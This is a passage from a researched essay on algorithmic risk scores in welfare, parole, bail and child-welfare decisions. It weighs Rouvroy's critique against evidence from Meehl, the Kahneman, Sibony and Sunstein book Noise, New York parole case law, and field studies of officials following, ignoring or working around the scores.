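Rouvroy told Hourdeaux that these systems cover "very different things", but her theory tends to treat them as alike. In 2013 she suggested that profiling reduces the pressure to conform in advance, because people cannot adjust to a norm they cannot see. Two years later she told Hourdeaux that people who know they are under surveillance will inevitably conform. Both claims could be true, the first of invisible pricing and the second of police patrols, but then the effect depends on the system, which leaves little to say about algorithms in general. Porter's explanation applies more widely, since a hostile reviewer can hold an official to a checklist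 as easily as to a neural network.

Critics can also object that Rouvroy credits algorithms with too much power, since some researchers have watched officials ignore algorithmic scores. She says that whether the predictions work "is not really crucial" to her argument. For some purposes she is right, because a lender can still refuse someone a loan over a false profile. But she also claims that algorithmic government neutralises uncertainty about what people will do, which it could hardly do if its predictions were poor.

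Rouvroy's account of error has a similar problem. She told Hourdeaux that such systems hardly make errors, because the algorithm uses each one to improve. This is hard to reconcile with her point that acting on a prediction hides what would otherwise have happened. If a judge detains a harmless man, the database never records that he would have behaved well, so the software can't learn from the mistake. Pre-emptive systems are therefore probably worse at correcting themselves than she supposes, which makes them less powerful without reducing the harm they do.

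Rouvroy and Berns add that when software is used to detect fraud or terrorism, nobody will count false positives as failures, since the aim is to miss no true case. Suppose software flags 1,000 of 10,000 claimants and catches all ten fraudsters. By this standard it has succeeded, although 990 of its flags are wrong. An office that must pay staff to check 1,000 files will probably mind these errors, but an office that simply stops the payments might not, because the claimants bear most of the harm.

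Rouvroy and Berns can be defended against the charge of exaggeration. They deny that these systems arise without human intentions or that people are wholly in their grip, and claim only that power now reaches people mainly through their profiles and less through their understanding and will. Rouvroy goes further in her 2016 essay, writing that algorithms do not "govern", because they have no political programme and merely optimise the existing state of affairs. Her example is an app that Boston used to find potholes from the movements of residents' phones. Poor neighbourhoods had fewer smartphones and so got fewer repairs. This version of the critique is easier to defend, but it is less specific to algorithms. A city that sent repair crews wherever residents wrote letters of complaint would probably have neglected some poor neighbourhoods too.

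Later work lends the theory some support while limiting its scope. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* reports a study in which 47 master's students used European data protection law to request their own data from platforms such as Netflix and TikTok. The exercise led them to reflect on the platforms' power over them, although the theory holds that profiling prevents such reflection. However, 77% had never made such a request before, and the researchers guided the students, so most users may well reflect as little as Rouvroy thinks. *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives* finds that digital border systems sort people into shifting "clusters" that defy stable collective representation. Travellers who don't know they share a category would find it hard to protest against it together.

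The last objection is that Rouvroy idealises what algorithms replace. A claimant waiting for rent money may not value the law's delays, and the Corps relied on patronage before outsiders attacked its figures. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter warns that a system of personal discretion is especially bad for people others are likely to see as different, even when nobody bears them ill will. He adds that rules can still leave some room for professional discretion.

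Rouvroy anticipates part of this objection in her 2017 article, where she asks whether unusual people might fare better under profiles than under human prejudice. She answers that bias of the kind in her employability example becomes harder to contest, because profiles do not openly correspond to any group that people recognise. This is a fair point against profiles, but it doesn't show that claimants would be better off with an official who uses no algorithm and doesn't explain her decisions to anyone.

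### Predictions beyond psychology

Porter's history suggests that an official's exposure to outside scrutiny affects how often she follows a recommendation, even when her opinion of the software stays the same. A purely psychological account, based on factors such as workload, trust in machines and screen design, would miss this. Suppose two officials both consider a score unreliable, but only one expects a hostile audit. If Porter's history is a good guide, that official will follow the score more often. Training her to distrust it would not help, because she already does, but changing who reviews her decisions and what reasons they accept might.

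The sophistication of the technology should also matter less than a psychologist of automation might expect. A ratio calculated by hand could bind officials as firmly as machine learning does if outsiders can check decisions against it. People who oppose a recommendation would likely learn over time to bring their own figures, as the railways did against the Corps, and those who cannot afford an analyst would likely lose influence.

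Rouvroy and Berns's theory also applies to officials who have no automation bias. Even if they read every file, caught every factual mistake and overrode recommendations freely, the profile would still define need and risk for the next claimant. If the theory is right, an agency could have excellent supervisors for years and never reconsider what its scores ought to measure.

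## The case for making officials answer to the recommendation

The companies that attacked the Corps of Engineers were protecting their profits, but they had a point, because nobody can check a judgment that an expert won't explain. Some psychologists and economists similarly criticize judges and parole boards, whose discretion they consider inconsistent and sometimes biased. If they are right, an official who departs from a tested recommendation should have a reason, and some of the pressure that worries Rouvroy is useful.

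### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts who weigh facts about a person in their heads with formulas that combine facts using fixed weights. For a fair comparison, he wanted both to start from the same facts, and he wanted researchers to rule out formulas that merely fitted the cases used to build them. The formulas usually did at least as well as the experts. In a later preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the expert.

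*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with one of these contests, which concerned parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers met prisoners, rated their risk and advised the parole board. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, for instance by absconding or committing a crime. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with these failures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula based on the type of offence, past convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is better but still poor, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

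The board followed the interviewer's advice in all but one of 743 cases, with no algorithm involved. That rate doesn't prove that the board deferred, but it hardly suggests much independent judgment. Critics who contrast algorithmic advice with officials' independent judgment may be using a standard that officials rarely met before.

Dawes and colleagues also explain why an expert's intuition adds so little. Researchers can split her judgments into three parts: random inconsistency, a part that a simple weighted sum of the facts would reproduce, and a stable remainder that presumably contains her intuition. In the studies Dawes and colleagues review, only the second part is related to what happens. A hunch that an official cannot explain would then be a bad reason to depart from a formula.

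Dawes tested the appeal of special cases on his own colleagues, who chose graduate students for the University of Oregon's psychology department. He told them they would see only applicants above a cut-off based on grades and test scores, then secretly included some from below it who had another strength. Nobody noticed, and the colleagues rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes and his co-authors explain that for every one of them, an applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength. A welfare official who makes an exception for a sympathetic claimant may likewise be forgetting equally sympathetic claimants whose files she read less closely.

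Meehl did not think that experts should never depart. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. Some of the exceptions to Meehl's finding fit this pattern, because they involve doctors who had examined the patient and knew things that the formula did not. When experts were free to adjust a formula's output as they liked, however, they did worse than the formula alone in the few settings that researchers had tried by 1993. (Later studies of real overrides are a separate matter.)

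### Two officials and one file

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein shift the focus from experts' average error to disagreement among experts. They define "noise" as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case.

Suppose the true chance that claim F is wrong is 28%. One welfare official reads the file and puts the chance at 8%, and another puts it at 48%. Their average is exactly right, so together they show no bias. But the office holds payment on any claim it puts above 20%, so the first official would pay at once and the second would hold the money. The claimant's rent depends on which official gets the file. The two errors don't cancel out, because only one of the officials handles the claim.

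Statisticians often measure this kind of error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, which gives

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

For the two officials this is 0² + 20² = 400. A formula that always put such claims at 33% would be biased by five points and have no noise, so its score would be 25. By this measure, a slightly biased formula is far better than two officials who are right on average. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review essay on the book, concludes that reducing noise is in principle as important as reducing bias. But consistency alone is worth little, because an office that held every claim would also have no noise.

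Officials can disagree widely about the same case. Econlib's *Should Humans Be More Like Machines?*, a review of *Noise*, repeats the book's account of a 1977 survey in which 47 judges considered the same cases. Their recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from thirty days to five years. Findings like this helped bring about the federal sentencing guidelines. An office can check for such disagreement with a "noise audit", which USApp's *Book Review* describes as having the same people judge several cases and studying their answers. If its officials already agree, the office has less to gain from making them explain themselves.

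Kahneman wanted to go further than a duty to give reasons. People and machines could work together "provided that machines have the last word", he said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan. He would let a bank employee overrule a loan approval on learning that the borrower had been arrested for fraud, but he thought such cases were rare. A duty to give reasons leaves the last word with the official and only requires her to name the fact she is relying on.

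### The New York bail simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) is the best-known attempt to measure the harm from judges' discretion. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 to train an algorithm to predict how defendants would behave if released, using only information that judges had at the bail hearing. They then simulated a rule that released defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. They estimated that the rule could have jailed 42% fewer people than the judges did, with no increase in crime.

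"Crime" is imprecise here because the main outcome was failure to appear in court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that the city's judges are supposed to predict this outcome.

The harder problem is that nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed they would have behaved like released defendants who looked the same in the data. Suppose judges jailed ten people whose released counterparts failed to appear 10% of the time. If the algorithm released all ten, the simulation would count one failure. But the judges may have jailed them because of something missing from the data, such as an outburst in the courtroom, and the true number could be four. The simulation would then make the algorithm look better than it is.

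As a check, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. Researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 without guessing. The algorithm did better on this test too, but the 42% figure still depends on the assumption about people judges jailed. In the journal version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) add that judges may care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts.

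They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges seem to treat uninformative details as if they were informative. Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That estimate doesn't show whether most judges make such mistakes.

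Albright notes in her slides that studies like this one leave out judges who see advice and can refuse it. New York also changed its law in January 2020 and began releasing people charged with nonviolent offences without bail, whatever their risk. Yale Scientific described risk assessment there as essentially obsolete.

### A duty that protects the prisoner

The rule-of-law argument for requiring officials to explain departures from a recommendation is that courts can then review their reasons. If a parole board says why it departed from a risk score, a court can compare the reason with the file, which it cannot do when the board relies on an unstated intuition. This argument does not depend on algorithms being better than people.

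New York has written a version of this duty into its parole rules. The Board of Parole uses COMPAS, a tool that rates prisoners on scales such as the risk of felony violence. In 2015 a prisoner's lawyer complained to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, that Board members could use the tool "in any manner they wish". A regulation in force since September 2017, *Parole release decision-making* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, covers denials of release that depart from the scores. As worded at the end of 2024, it requires the Board to specify the scale from which it departed and "provide an individualized reason for such departure". A companion rule, *Post-interview requirements and considerations*, requires detailed reasons for every denial.

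| Board's decision | Low risk scores | High risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Neither rule requires reasons | Neither rule requires reasons, even though the Board has gone against the scores |
| Deny | Detailed reasons, plus an individualized reason for any departure from a scale | Detailed reasons |

The duty therefore depends mainly on whether the prisoner stays in prison. Rouvroy's official takes a personal risk by freeing someone against an algorithm's advice, while New York's rule creates the opposite pressure by making it harder to hold someone with low scores. When the state proposed the change in 2016, the New York State Bar Association Committee on Civil Rights commended the apparent recognition that risk and needs principles should play a greater role.

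Courts have had trouble deciding what counts as a departure. COMPAS scores are predictions, so the Board can agree that a prisoner is low risk and still deny parole for some other reason. In *Matter of Foy v New York State Parole Bd* (2024), the Board acknowledged Kenneth Foy's low scores but said releasing him would trivialise the harm to his victims, one of whom he had paralysed. A trial court in Dutchess County held that the Board owed no further explanation because it had never said it was departing from a scale. The judge reasoned that the Board would otherwise have to explain every low score whenever it denied parole.

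A month later, a trial court in Manhattan carried out the kind of review promised in the rule-of-law argument when it set aside a denial in *Green v Towns* (2024). The Board had said that it "departs from" Yvette Green's low scores, particularly on felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement, but it gave no reason. In court, it argued that it had been concerned about her judgment and compassion. The judge found nothing in the assessment to support the departure and ordered a new hearing, partly because the Board had also ignored other evidence in her favour.

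Together, the two decisions discourage the Board from admitting that it departed from the scores, because it must justify a departure it admits but can avoid doing so by saying it "considered" the scores. The Manhattan court had been stricter in *Hill v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2020). The Board had called George Hill's scores "mixed" and announced no departure, but the judge still annulled the denial, partly because it lacked an individualized reason.

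The cases can perhaps be reconciled. The Board claimed that Hill would probably break the law again, which contradicted his low risk scores. It objected to releasing Foy because of the gravity of his crimes, which a risk score doesn't measure. Neither court put the distinction this way, but it would explain the rule. The Board would need a special reason to dispute a prediction, but its ordinary reasons would be enough when it argued that something else mattered more.

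Appeal courts defer heavily to the Board. In *Matter of Hibbert v New York State Div. of Parole* (2023), the Appellate Division's Third Department upheld a denial despite a low score, noting that the prisoner had refused programmes on substance abuse and anger. In *Matter of Mills v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2024), the same court held that the Board must consider COMPAS but need not discuss every factor, and it reviewed the decision only for "irrationality bordering on impropriety". Foy has appealed, and in March 2026 the Second Department refused to dismiss his appeal as academic, so the narrow reading was still open to challenge then. A 2025 bill in the New York State Legislature would let courts review the reasons for a departure and stop the Board from relying solely on the original offence.

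### Reasons without numbers

New York's rule also suggests a reply to Rouvroy. It requires an individualized reason, but its wording does not require a quantifiable one, so a fact such as a prisoner's refusal to attend a programme could be enough.

Rouvroy's harder case was the official who accepts a prediction but wants to be merciful. The reply is that an institution can write mercy into the rule. New York's regulation already requires the Board to consider the "diminished culpability of youth" when someone is serving life for a crime they committed before age 18. A welfare office could raise its threshold from 20% to 50% for anyone who faces eviction within two weeks. The official could then pay claim F on the basis of an eviction notice. Her manager would have to defend the judgment that delay is four times as bad for these claimants as for others. Every claimant with a notice would benefit,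 including those who make a poor impression.

Rouvroy's defenders can answer that a rule covers only the hardships its writers thought of, while she was concerned with mercy in cases nobody could have foreseen. They can also question how much Meehl's results prove. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts those results but points out that they concern problems with few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, where researchers judge decisions only on average. A formula that makes fewer mistakes across a thousand files may still be wrong about what an office owes one claimant. Some critics object to basing the decision on a prediction at all. A researcher named Dressel told Yale Scientific, "We shouldn't sacrifice anyone's liberty until they've had a fair trial."

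Officials can also give reasons that explain nothing, so a stricter duty to give reasons might produce longer boilerplate. The Board denied Hill parole in 2019 and again in 2020, and both times it repeated the statute's phrases about breaking the law and the welfare of society without explaining why they applied to him.

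## The case that officials keep their discretion

New York's parole board met its duty to give reasons by repeating the statute, which would not surprise researchers who watch officials at work. Lipsky argued that frontline workers, whom he called street-level bureaucrats, have too many cases to handle properly and invent routines to cope, and that these routines become, in effect, the policy the public gets. If he is right, workers will treat a risk score as one more instruction from head office and either fit it into their routines or find a way round it. Fieldwork has found many officials who ignore the advice or explain it away, and some who adjust the data until the advice suits them, whereas Rouvroy expected officials to copy most recommendations into their decisions.

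### Judges who ignored the tool

*Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) uses ethnographic research at several sites to compare how web journalists and legal professionals use algorithms. In both settings, Christin found that the algorithms' actual effects differed from the intended ones, a gap she calls "decoupling". Both groups protected their daily work by dragging their feet, gaming the system and openly criticising it. Journalists and legal professionals have little else in common, so this behaviour probably isn't peculiar to courts.

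She later worked with the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who had studied the Los Angeles police. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2021) attribute the resentment they saw among police and court staff to fears that the software would erode their skills and that managers would use it to watch them.

In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) found judges who ignored a tool for more mundane reasons. In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The judge never sees the total, which runs from 0 to 18. If it is low or high, a form shows "Additional Information", which advises the judge to order a report on the defendant before sentencing. Otherwise the form shows "NA". The state hoped the reports would help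 judges identify people who could receive alternative sentences.

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. The state sentencing commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Most of the judges had no use for the advice. Out of habit, some ordered a report for every trial case and others almost never ordered one, and nearly half did not find the reports helpful. Following the advice could also harm defendants, because a report can take 60 days or more and they may spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep someone there for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Others had barely heard of the tool. One did not believe Pruss's claim that the county was using it and phoned a supervising judge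 during the interview.

Many judges also worried that the tool was biased or ignored the defendant's humanity, but Pruss thinks distrust was a secondary reason. Most of them wanted more data when sentencing, and a small majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. One self-described "cheerleader" for such tools preferred a more detailed one that the county already had.

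Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed those who agreed to talk, so her sample is small and self-selected. She argues that these judges probably knew more about risk assessment than their colleagues, which would make their neglect of the tool more striking. She also discloses that she takes part in activism against this kind of technology, but the commission's figures don't depend on her interviews.

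Pennsylvania clearly contradicts Rouvroy's idea that any recommendation creates a duty to justify refusing it, since a judge who has never heard of a recommendation can hardly feel obliged to rebut it. The case is a poor test of the rest of her argument, however, because this recommendation was about as weak as one can be. An earlier version showed the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The commission removed both after receiving more than 100 public testimonies, most of them hostile. According to Pruss, some activists see the weakened tool as a win. They may be right, since they had removed much of its prescriptive force before any judge used it.

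### What caseworkers did with the scores

Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers film its officials before and after they saw an algorithm's output. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. The teams spent an average of about 12 minutes per report deciding whether to investigate it.

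The county chose at random which teams could see a score from 1 to 20, based on 460 pieces of information about the family's past. The score predicted how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years. Children who scored below 9 had a less than 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for those who scored 20. Teams with access were told to discuss the report and reach a view first, then open the score and factor it into their decision.

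When the score matched the team's view, the team noted the agreement and moved on. "If your decision is supported", one caseworker said, "you're good." Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated caseworkers. One team could not decide whether a complicated case justified an investigation, so they opened the score and found an 8, which they thought was about as inconclusive as their own discussion. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The tool therefore helped least with the borderline cases that teams most needed help with.

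This was partly because nobody had given them a threshold. The screen also displayed the predicted removal rate at each score, so a team could have decided to investigate every child above, say, 10%, but Eiermann and colleagues saw no team reason this way. If the county had set a cut-off at 10, the 8 would have meant "close the case" and the 12 would have meant "investigate", and neither would have looked neutral. The caseworkers' freedom in the middle of the range is therefore evidence about predictions and not about recommendations, which are the subject of Rouvroy's argument.

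When a score contradicted the team, the caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering. They argued that it lacked context or gave too much weight to a family's history or particular risk factors. One team closed a neglect case despite a score of 19. A caseworker pointed out that the boy was given soap, "even if it's small pieces", that he had eventually made it home from school, and that nobody had reported him as malnourished. Teams justified closing four other cases by noting that the family was already in contact with social workers or that the parents had been referred to a counsellor.

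The caseworkers' colleagues accepted these reasons, which contain no figures. This is direct evidence against Rouvroy's claim that only quantifiable arguments are acceptable, at least among colleagues in a closed meeting. It is weaker evidence about what an official could say to an outside auditor after a child had been hurt.

Some of the criticisms were sound. The tool left out the current report by design, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. Other criticisms were mistaken, which shows that officials can keep their discretion without using it well. Caseworkers often assumed that a parent's criminal record affected the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

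Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but a caseworker took the uncertain cause of the child's cuts more seriously because of a score of 16. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation. Only some of the 207 reports went to teams with access to scores, so the share of decisions that changed among those teams was higher than two in 207, but still low.

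A statistical test also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but there were too few cases to rule out a moderate one. For a ten-point rise in the score, the plausible change in the odds of an investigation ranged from a drop of more than half to a near doubling. The test also measures influence only indirectly, since a team's decision could match a score it never opened.

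The caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them, and the tool was new. Perhaps more importantly, they formed a view before they saw the score. The same people might behave quite differently in an office that put the score at the top of the file.

### A larger county, where the effect faded

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a similar tool in a large county in the western United States, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Because of a technical limitation, only teams that met in the morning, not the afternoon, could see the score. Access to the score seems to have reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some families from formal investigations to a less intrusive assessment. The effects were modest and came mostly in the first months. Megan Stevenson had reported a similar return to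 old habits among Kentucky's judges.

The study has serious weaknesses. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their method as comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool was introduced, but they later concede that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. They also say the effects did not extend to higher-risk reports, but one set of their estimates points to slightly more investigations of high-risk reports when the score was available. Vaithianathan belongs to the research centre that helped develop Douglas County's tool, although that gives her no obvious reason to report small effects.

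It is also unclear why the tool's measured effect shrank over time even as staff consulted the score more often. They may have learned to look at the score without letting it change their decisions. But the county's caseworkers did not work in fixed teams, so someone who learned from the tool in the morning could have applied the lesson in an afternoon meeting. The gap between morning and afternoon decisions would then close because the tool had changed both. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that staff used the tool enough to learn its patterns, but acknowledge that staff may have internalised its predictions.

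### Following the advice for some people only

Officials who keep their discretion may use it unevenly, following advice that fits their stereotypes and disregarding advice that does not. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this "selective adherence." Automation bias, by contrast, would not depend on whom the advice was about.

Court data contain patterns that look like selective adherence. Pruss cites research finding that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges who used a risk tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Neither pattern proves that stereotypes were the cause, because judges also see information that the score leaves out. Discretion can also reduce disparities. Staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny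 County, Pennsylvania, narrowed the racial gap that its scores would have produced.

An overall override rate would hide this problem. Suppose the welfare office's software recommends holding 20 claims, ten from people born locally and ten from immigrants. An official pays four of the local claimants anyway but only one of the immigrants. She has overridden a quarter of the recommendations, which makes her seem to be using her own judgment. But she followed nine of the ten recommendations about immigrants, so for them the advice was close to a directive, and she could defend each of those nine decisions by pointing to the software.

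### Why advice binds in some offices

Disagreeing with the tool placed very little burden on Pennsylvania's judges and Douglas County's caseworkers. Virginia's pretrial officers, who advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial, had less freedom. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. A Virginia officer who overrides the tool's recommendation must justify doing so to the court in writing, and under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations.

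| Setting | What officials saw | What disagreement involved | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania judges (Pruss) | "Additional Information" or "NA" | Little or nothing, since some did not know about the tool | Almost none used it |
| Douglas County caseworkers (Eiermann and colleagues) | A score from 1 to 20, after discussion | Persuading colleagues, with a possible review by a supervisor | Two decisions changed |
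| Caseworkers in a western county (Haim and Vaithianathan) | A score with a colour and a risk category | The usual team discussion | Modest effects, mostly early on |
| Virginia pretrial officers (Riley) | A recommendation to release or detain | A written justification and a 15% limit | Formal overrides and several ways around the limit |

Under the limit, an officer with 200 cases could override 30 recommendations. If he disagreed with a thirty-first, he could leave it in place and describe his concerns in a note to the court, which did not count as an override. Some officers went further and changed the inputs. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to a cutoff, he went back to the entries on employment and drug use to "play with it and change it" and see whether the recommendation changed. He kept the change if he thought it was legitimate.

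Officers could change a recommendation by changing the data they entered, and loose definitions gave them room to do so. In one agency, an officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment while a colleague required 30. When an officer alters an entry and then accepts the new recommendation, the file records agreement. An agency's acceptance rate can therefore be high because officials obey the software or because they have learned how to get the recommendation they want.

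Pretrial officers in Kentucky do a similar job under tighter central control. Staff in state-run call centres calculate the scores, using a tool that needs no interview with the defendant, so local officers have fewer entries to adjust. But these officers also write reports on matters such as a defendant's finances, past conduct and drug use, which they can use to persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. Brayne and Christin argue more generally that predictive software moves discretion into less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable.

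Tight rules on overrides may therefore fail to remove discretion, but they still affect how officials use it. An official who must disguise her judgment as a data entry can't explain it openly, and the defendant has little chance of contesting it. Some officers also do what the rules intend, including one who believed nobody should ever override the tool. Another overrode it so often that the state questioned him. The state never punished him, but he knew it reviewed his compliance rate "from time to time".

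Rouvroy's account of blame fits Virginia only in part. Several officers feared blame, but this led some of them to reject the software's advice. They recommended detention for people charged with rape or child abuse, even when the software recommended release, because they did not want to be blamed for a later crime. Following the software did not reliably protect officers either. After prosecutors made officers feel personally responsible for the software's recommendations, one agency added a disclaimer to its reports saying that the recommendations were generated automatically.

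Status probably also matters. A judge in Pruss's study said that voters had "elected [them] to be a judge, not a robot", and few clerks could say anything similar to a manager. In Polish job centres, for instance, clerks seldom changed the category that an algorithm assigned to an unemployed person. Much of the research on resistance concerns judges and police officers, who Eiermann and colleagues note are comparatively well paid and have considerable status. Their behaviour is weak evidence that a benefits clerk on a short contract is equally free.

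Status can't be the whole explanation, though, because Douglas County's caseworkers had a weak institutional position and still rarely deferred. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that an established process protected them. The caseworkers decided by consensus, under a procedure that they trusted and the county had approved, and they didn't expect supervisors to object routinely. This is roughly what Porter's history would predict, since the caseworkers mainly answered to one another rather than to suspicious outsiders. In one meeting, a team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". If supervisors had done so every week, caseworkers might have deferred much more often.

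### The pull of extreme scores

Even where officials mostly decided for themselves, very high scores had some influence. Both of the changed decisions in Douglas County followed high scores and led to more scrutiny of the family. In the larger randomised trial that produced the transcripts, caseworkers with access to scores were also slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, but they were no less likely to close low-risk ones.

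Haim and Vaithianathan found a similar effect of colour in a county where the display changed from orange to red when the predicted risk passed a threshold. Reports just above the threshold led to more investigations than reports just below it, although their predicted risks were nearly the same. The county had deliberately avoided saying what caseworkers should do about a red score, but the caseworkers seem to have read it as advice. Most of the other colour changes had no detectable effect.

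This is prescriptive force in Rouvroy's sense, and it is strongest at the top of the scale, where a missed case would look worst for the official. The average effect across all cases could be close to zero even if a score of 20 put considerable pressure on a team, and a parent whose child scores 20 isn't helped by caseworkers ignoring a score of 11.

Evidence of discretion may also encourage managers to restrict it. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma in which a tool either changes little or needs stronger enforcement. One option they raise is to presume that every report with a high or very high score warrants an investigation, unless the team overrides the presumption and gives its reasons. Staff would then need to justify a decision only when they chose not to investigate, at the end of the scale where scores already have the most influence. The caseworker who closed a case with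 a score of 19 could still cite the soap and the journey home from school, but she would have to do so in writing, to a supervisor who might not be convinced.

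## Whether a recommendation changes decisions beyond the information it carries

A red score may have led caseworkers to investigate because it convinced them a child was in danger, or because they thought ignoring it would look bad later. Rouvroy's argument depends on the second reason, since advice that only informs people does not bind them.

To separate the effect of a recommendation's information from the effect of its pressure, researchers need officials who already know a prediction and then start to receive a recommendation based on it. If the recommendation matters only for the information it carries, their decisions should stay the same. Kentucky's bail judges were in roughly this position in June 2011, and Albright uses their decisions to test whether a recommendation has an effect of its own.

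### Kentucky adds advice to an existing score

Kentucky's pretrial officers scored each defendant with twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case alone added seven points. The officers told the judge over the phone whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the score.

House Bill 463, a state law that took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended "lenient bail" (release without having to post money) for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. Judges could reject the recommendation with a few words to the officer. The legislature was asking for a big change, because the recommendation covered 90% of cases and judges had been granting lenient bail in only about a third. A cut-off of 4 points on the risk score would have matched their existing practice.

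Albright studied the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, though the table behind her main estimate lists 142,466 cases. She left out the many minor offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change would have altered the mix of defendants.

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who were covered by the new advice, with high-risk defendants, who were not. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail. Afterwards their rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly 50%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. One weakness is that she has less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed the scoring in March.

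She then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those with 13 points and those with 14 are about equally risky, but only those with 13 had a recommendation for lenient bail. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of this gap was unrelated to the recommendation, because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that leaves about 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 40% on the 16% rate among defendants who scored 14.

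### Removing the effect of the score

The estimate of 6.2 points may be too high for the effect of the advice alone. Before the law, judges and officers could leave the risk level out of the phone call, but afterwards they had to discuss it, so some judges may have started hearing the prediction and the advice at the same time.

Albright estimates how often judges used the risk levels before the law by looking at the boundary between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same. The label made a difference of 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 percentage points after it, when every judge was supposed to hear the label. If the label affects all judges equally when they hear it, they must have been using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

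The 6.2 points therefore include the effect of the advice, *R*, plus the effect of the label in the other 20% of cases. If *L* is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", then

$$R = 6.2 - 0.20 \times L$$

Albright cannot measure *L* directly, but she can calculate its maximum. The old gap of 6.5 points combined 80% of *L* with any effect of felony convictions, so *L* is at most 6.5 divided by 0.80, or 8.1 points. The advice accounts for the full 6.2 points if *L* is zero and for 4.6 points if *L* is 8.1. Dividing both estimates by the base rate of 16% gives Albright's main result, that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30 to 40% for cases near the cut-off.

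This range covers only the uncertainty about labels, not statistical error, which could be considerable because few cases date from before the law and the two-point difference used to calculate the 80% was not statistically significant. The range also assumes that judges who had ignored the labels would react to them the same way as judges who had used them.

Albright's other check needs fewer assumptions and is probably more persuasive. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge can easily see without an algorithm that such a person is low risk, so the label should add almost no information. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

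| Cases | Lenient bail without the advice | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk cases | 31% | About 15 | About 50% |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 14.8 | 25% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 | About 60% |
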